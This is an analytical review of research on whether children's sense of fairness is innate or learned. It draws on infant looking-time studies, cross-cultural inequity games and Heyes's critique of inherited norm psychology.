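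Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that the less generous infants were attending to the physical events. The actor's arm had moved for slightly longer toward the person who got more, so a larger portion made physical sense. Infants may instead expect others to share as they would themselves, which would fit Byrnes's idea that people understand others through a model of their own feelings.

Sommerville (2013) found the same link between looking and sharing in a later experiment, in which 15-month-olds looked longer at unequal splits but 12-month-olds didn't. In *Developmental Differences in Infants’ Fairness Expectations From 6 to 15 Months*, Ziv and Sommerville tested 150 infants and found that the expectation of equal splits appeared between 6 and 12 months. Around that age, infants who had started sharing at home were more likely to have it. Perhaps they learn about sharing by doing it, or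 perhaps sharing and expecting equal splits both depend on something else that is maturing.

### Four-month-olds and cookies

If four-month-olds expect equal shares, they can't have learned this from much experience, because most of them have never eaten or shared a cookie. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019) made the task as easy as they could. An experimenter either gave two puppets one cookie each or gave both cookies to the same puppet.

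Nine-month-olds looked longer at the unequal split in three experiments, for an average of 22.8 seconds compared with 14.7 for the equal split. Four-month-olds did too, for 25.1 seconds compared with 12.0. Having an older sibling made no difference. But when there were four cookies, the nine-month-olds looked for about as long at a 3–1 split as at a 2–2 split. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think infants have an abstract expectation of fairness from very early on, but at first can't keep track of numbers well enough to apply it to more than a couple of objects. That would explain why Ziv and Sommerville, who used 3–1 splits, found no effect at six months.

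The result for four-month-olds is less secure than it seems. In the group that watched an equal split between lively puppets, the researchers kept ten infants and excluded six for looking unusually long. Four of the six had looked until the time limit, and two were statistical outliers. Researchers use such rules because a baby who never looks away may just be staring, but the claim depends on infants losing interest in equal splits quickly, and these six didn't. If the six looked for 47 seconds on average, including them would eliminate the difference in looking time.

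The overall effect was also very large, at 1.34 standard deviations across the four experiments, and small experiments often overestimate effects. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (Meristo, Szepanski and Strid, 2025) tested 54 Swedish 18-month-olds, excluded hardly any, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with 65% of the toddlers looking longer at the unequal split. It used a 3–1 split and showed both outcomes at once, so the two effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, the tendency was modest and about a third of the toddlers didn't show it, which makes it look less like a principle that every human is born with.

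Looking times can also be hard to interpret. In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, Meristo and Surian (2014) found that 10-month-olds looked longer when someone hit or took things from a character that had shared unequally than when the victim had shared equally. But Surian and colleagues describe an experiment by Geraci and Surian in which nine-month-olds looked longer when someone hit the fair character. Researchers have treated both results as evidence that infants evaluate how others share. Infants evidently could tell the characters apart in both experiments, but it is hard to know what they expected if longer looking in either direction counts as support.

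### Sweden and Kenya

Almost all of this research used infants from Western countries. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* (Meristo and Zeidler, 2022) showed 54 infants between 12 and 20 months old a cartoon in which a circle with a face delivered two strawberries to a pair of identical triangles. Sixteen of the infants were Swedish, and the other 38 were from two Kenyan groups, the Samburu and the Kikuyu. The Samburu are mostly semi-nomadic herders led by older men. The Kikuyu have traditionally been farmers, and their society is less hierarchical.

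The Swedish infants looked longer when one triangle got both strawberries. The Samburu infants looked longer when each triangle got one, as if they expected an unequal split. The Kikuyu infants looked at both outcomes for about the same time. Meristo and Zeidler suggest that in a small community where everyone knows everyone, people can even out the shares over months or years. An infant who sees only one occasion at a time would mostly see unequal shares.

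This is the best evidence that experience affects what infants expect, and it is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of an innate concept. Surian and colleagues suggest that the universal principle might be only that people should treat like cases alike, and that which differences matter depends on the culture. But the two triangles were identical, so under that principle the Samburu infants should have expected each to get one strawberry.

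The result also fits poorly with bootstrapping from envy. Samburu babies presumably dislike going without just as much as Swedish babies do. If infants' expectations about strangers grew out of that dislike, the two groups should have had similar expectations.

But each infant saw only one of the two endings, so each society's comparison rests on only about eight to ten infants per ending. Infants who find a task difficult sometimes look longer at what they *do* expect. If the cartoon was harder for Samburu infants, who rarely see screens, their result could mean the opposite of what it seems to. Meristo and Zeidler think this is unlikely because all three groups watched the cartoon equally attentively, but they say the Samburu result needs confirmation. A nativist could also reply that infants everywhere start out expecting equality and that the Samburu infants had learned otherwise by their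 first birthday.

Differences among Swedish toddlers also suggest that learning plays a part. In the 2025 study, the 12 toddlers who attended preschool spent about 66% of their looking time on the unequal split. The others spent 54%, which was not clearly different from 50%. At preschool, toddlers see adults hand out snacks and settle disputes over toys every day. However, the preschool group was small, and parents who send their children to preschool early may differ in other ways. Toddlers with older siblings showed, if anything, slightly less interest in the unequal split. This may be chance, or older siblings may not be good examples of fairness.

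### Turning down candy

From about age four, children can show what they care about by giving something up. Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe introduced the inequity game in their 2011 paper "I had so much it didn't seem fair." Two children sit across from each other at a device with trays of candy. One child can pull a handle to accept the division, so that both get their candy, or another handle to reject it, so that neither gets any. They found that American children aged four to seven often refused one candy when the other child would get four. Only the eight-year-olds also refused four candies when the other child would get one.

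For *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) then ran the game with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share more often than an equal one. This happened by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in just three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to refuse the *larger* share, and they did so several years later. The Ugandan children went to schools with frequent Western visitors, so they may have picked up Western norms, though Blake and colleagues don't regard this as established.

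The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows how different the two refusals are. Refusing leaves both children with nothing, so U = 0. A child who accepts one candy against four has U = 1 − 3α, so anyone with an α above 1/3 should refuse. A child who accepts four candies against one has U = 4 − 3β, so only someone with a β above 4/3 should refuse. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is always below 1, because a person with a higher β would throw away money to reduce their lead. Nobody would therefore refuse the larger share in the original version of the formula.

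The children who refused the larger share must have had some further reason. They may have been following a rule they had learned, or they may have wanted to look fair, since the other child and an experimenter were watching. Children may also start refusing the larger share later partly because they give up four candies by doing so, but only one by refusing the smaller share.

This pattern fits bootstrapping better than the infant studies do. Children in every society dislike getting less than others, but their willingness to give up an advantage depends on where they live. If fairness were a single innate concept that directly motivated people, it would be hard to explain why children apply it for years only when they get less than others.

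A child who refuses one candy when the other child would get four may not be thinking about fairness. Blake and colleagues think the child may be applying a norm of equality selfishly or may just want to stop a rival from getting ahead. They cite earlier research in which the refusals seemed to come from spite. Competition could also explain why the Maya children began refusing so late, because most of them knew the child they were playing with and may have felt less need to compete. Unlike the capuchins that turned down cucumber, a child who refuses in this game takes away the other child's food, so wanting the better food can't be the whole explanation.

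Children will also waste things to keep shares equal. In 2012, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson told children about two boys who had cleaned their room and asked how to divide five erasers between them. After the boys had two each, most six- to eight-year-olds chose to throw the fifth away instead of giving it to one of them. If one boy had worked harder, they usually gave it to him. Many children this age even threw an eraser away when they could have kept it themselves. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (2023), Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues repeated that last test with 120 Finnish children and found the same behavior from the age of five.

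Envy can explain why a child wouldn't want someone else to have the extra eraser, but not why she wouldn't want it herself. *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity* found that Canadian children were more averse to getting the larger share when they had to decide quickly, so older children don't seem to be overcoming their greed by careful thought. By that age the reaction seems fairly automatic, as a well-practiced habit or an innate intuition would be.

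### More societies, older children

If people have an innate sense of what each person deserves, children everywhere should consider how much each person worked when they divide a reward. In 2015, Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello tested this in three societies by having pairs of children collect things together and then divide the reward. German children divided it almost exactly in proportion to what each had collected. Samburu children ignored how much each had collected. Children of the Hai||om, a Namibian people who live partly by hunting and gathering, divided the reward more equally than the others and gave only a little weight to work. This is a problem for Baumard, who thinks a concern for contributions evolved among hunters and gatherers. He could reply that people who share with each other all their lives have no reason to match rewards to work after each task.

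In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) asked whether children would act on behalf of strangers. They tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Each child learned how a second, absent child had chosen to divide rewards with a third, and could punish the divider. In one version punishment was free, and in another the child had to give up rewards to punish.

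Children in all six countries punished selfish divisions, and some did so even when they had to give something up. McAuliffe and colleagues report that Canadian and American children punished more when they didn't have to give anything up, while Ugandan children punished selfishness more when they did. *Children across societies punish unfairness* argues that if a behavior appears relatively early in many cultures, this is some evidence that it is a core part of being human. The result shows that the behavior is widespread, but it doesn't show that it is innate, because five-year-olds have had five years to learn and adults in every society scold children who grab.

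Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a study published in 2026 by Dorsa Amir, McAuliffe and others, which compared more than 400 children between 5 and 13 years old. Some lived in Shuar communities in Ecuador, and the rest in Peru, Uganda, Canada or the United States. The researchers also asked children and adults in each place what people ought to do. According to Boston College, younger children tended to be self-interested everywhere, and as they got older they moved toward local adults' norms of fairness, which differed from place to place. This favors both cultural learning and bootstrapping over a detailed innate rule about how to share, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two, because on either account children start with selfish motives and learn the local rules.

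### Does the expectation come too early for envy?

The infant studies are the biggest problem for Byrnes's loop. Babies of 15 months, and perhaps much younger, seem to expect equal division between strangers, but children don't give something up to avoid a smaller share until they are about four. If Ben learned to recognize unequal shares from his distress at getting less, the distress should appear before the expectation. A baby watching two giraffes also has no share of her own, so an envy circuit would have nothing to react to.

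Defenders of the loop can reply that looking longer doesn't show that infants have an idea of fairness. Babies also stare at a toy that seems to pass through a wall, without thinking the toy has done anything wrong. By 15 months, a Western baby has been present at well over a thousand meals where people mostly got similar amounts. She could have learned to expect similar amounts without thinking anyone is obliged to provide them.

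Some experiments suggest that infants think better of people who share equally. In *The developmental roots of fairness* (2011), infants averaging 16 months old saw one character share equally and another share unequally, and then more often picked the picture of the fair one. *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* reports that infants who had seen a character help someone looked longer when it then shared unfairly (22.5 seconds) than when it shared fairly (13.5 seconds). When the character had hindered someone, infants looked at both outcomes for about the same time. These infants seem to have linked fairness to helpfulness, which goes beyond a rule about how to divide things. But they could have learned that link too, by noticing that people who are kind in one way tend to be kind in others.

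The evidence that infants prefer kinder characters has become weaker. Margoni and Surian combined many experiments in which infants reached for one of two characters, including some with fair and unfair characters, and found an overall preference for the kinder one. Then 37 laboratories jointly repeated the best-known experiment of this kind, in which one puppet helps a climber up a hill and another pushes the climber down. In results published in 2024, about 49% of 567 infants aged five to ten months chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The experiment tested helping rather than sharing, and the infants were younger than those in the 2011 study, but the result should still make us cautious about small experiments that report moral preferences in babies. Surian and colleagues also call for similar large replications of the fairness results.

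Another reply is that children may mind getting less long before they will give something up to avoid it. To refuse a smaller share in the inequity game, a child has to give up the candy in front of her, but she can protest without losing anything. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* notes that by the age of three or four, children are upset at receiving less than a peer, and babies as young as six months protest when their mother attends to a lifelike doll.

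This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because three is still later than 15 months, and a baby who protests about a doll wants attention, not an equal share. To support the original order, a study would have to show that babies get upset in their first year because someone else has more. That would be hard to show, because a baby who cries when she sees her brother's bigger piece of banana may just want more banana, regardless of how much he has.

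Children can learn to notice unequal shares by watching, just as they learn what a spider looks like, so envy doesn't seem to be what teaches them. An innate reaction could then make the concept matter to them. Children seem to know what is fair before they care enough to act on it. In 2013, Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris found that children as young as three said they should share stickers equally, but then kept most of them. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* reports that children disliked inequality between other people but, unlike adults, showed no dislike of having more than others themselves.

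This would change the fourth step of Byrnes's loop, in which the cortex forms the concept by learning to predict the reaction. In the revised version, the cortex already has something like the concept, and a predictor only has to connect it to the reaction. This claim is weaker, but it fits the rest of his theory, in which people learn most concepts by predicting what they see and hear. It also avoids the problem that a child who learned only from envy or frustration would form the wrong concept.

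### Heyes's case against an inherited norm psychology

If children can learn about equal shares by watching, they might not need any innate equipment for fairness. Heyes makes a similar but broader argument about social norms, mainly against a 2006 theory by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. They thought that children learn their society's rules but inherit two mechanisms for handling them. One picks out norms from other people's behavior. The other stores those norms and makes people want to obey them and punish anyone who doesn't.

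Sripada and Stich pointed out that every society has norms, that norms matter a great deal, that children follow them early without lessons, and that people obey them even when it doesn't pay. Heyes replies that none of this requires special inherited mechanisms:

- **Universality.** All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so people with the same general abilities could have found roughly similar solutions.
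- **Importance.** Reading and writing are very important in many societies, but they are too recent for evolution to have built mechanisms for them.
- **Early development.** A trait that appears early is good evidence of an innate mechanism only if children have had too little information to learn it. Adults constantly reveal their attitudes through casual remarks and emotional reactions, even when they aren't trying to teach.
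- **Motivation.** People might obey or punish at a cost because they mistakenly expect to meet the other person again, or because punishing has paid off before.

She also has evidence that the supposed mechanism doesn't treat norms as a separate category. In one experiment, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed." People seem to readily infer that what is common is right.

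This fills a gap in the learning explanation of the infant results. A baby who has only noticed that people usually get equal shares could, without an innate concept of justice, grow into a child who thinks they *should*. It would also explain how Samburu children could come to see unequal shares as proper.

Brain studies give Heyes some further support. When adults learn that others agree with their opinion of a face or a piece of music, areas involved in reward become more active, as they do when people receive money or food. Disagreement activates areas that also respond to punishment. The brain may therefore use ordinary reward learning to pick up norms. But these studies don't show whether people's liking for approval is innate, as Byrnes thinks, or learned.

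Heyes is also skeptical about innate motives for punishing strangers. She says that people outside the laboratory seldom go to much trouble to punish someone who has wronged a third party, and that in experiments they know a researcher is watching. The same doubt applies to children who give up rewards to punish someone who divides things selfishly.

Her argument shows that the usual evidence doesn't establish an inherited norm psychology, but it doesn't rule one out. Her stated aim is to have researchers test the two theories against each other, not to prove hers right. She also says less about why children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share. Perhaps they all discovered that it is bad to fall behind their rivals, but it isn't obvious how a child would discover this in a game where refusing leaves the child with less candy.

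### The nativist reply

Surian and colleagues answer mainly by pointing to the infants' age. Besides the experiment with four-month-olds and cookies, they cite work by Geraci and Surian in which infants of the same age preferred a character that had tried to share equally but failed. They doubt that slow, general learning could produce this preference in so short a time. Heyes agrees that a trait is probably innate if it appears before children could have learned it. But the results from very young infants still need to be confirmed in larger experiments.

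They also argue that infants respond to the features that matter for justice. The concept of justice, as they define it, has four parts: someone applies a rule impartially, an agent affects other agents (a flood can be bad but not unfair), people have an obligation to be just, and questions of justice typically come up when people make conflicting claims. Infants didn't seem to care how a person divided toys between motionless giraffes, which is good evidence that they attend to agency.

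The evidence for the other half of the concept is weaker. Infants associate fair and unfair behavior with rewards and punishments, but Surian and colleagues concede that this is only weak evidence of a sense of obligation, because people also punish those they merely dislike. Surian and colleagues also know of no direct evidence that infants connect fairness with conflicting claims. Without a sense of obligation, an infant's idea of justice would be hard to distinguish from an expectation about what people usually do.

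Their most interesting argument is about language. Children use words such as "fair" at a young age, even though nobody can point to fairness the way they can to a dog. A child who already had the concept would only need to attach the word to it. But adults say "that's not fair" mostly when someone has got less or has broken an agreement, and usually with some feeling. A child who could already recognize unequal shares might learn the word from those occasions.

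### An observation that could decide

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by following the same children from about four months to five years old in several societies, including one like the Samburu, where infants see a lot of unequal sharing. They would need to record how people around each child divide things, how the child reacts when someone else gets more, and what the child expects when strangers share. To distinguish envy from simply wanting the better food, they should also test how the child reacts when that food is visible but nobody gets it.

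Testing what Samburu infants expect at four months would be most informative. If they look longer at unequal splits, as the American infants did, and the pattern reverses by their first birthday, then people probably start with an expectation of equality that culture can overturn. If they have no expectation at four months, and infants in each society gradually come to expect what they see around them, then infants learn the expectation, and Heyes's account needs only to explain why children come to care about it.

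Bootstrapping also predicts a difference between children who have seen the same amount of sharing and heard the same scolding. Those who react more strongly when someone else gets more, and not just when they can't have what they want, should later be quicker to object to unfairness. If those reactions made no difference after researchers accounted for experience, an innate envy circuit would add little to the explanation.
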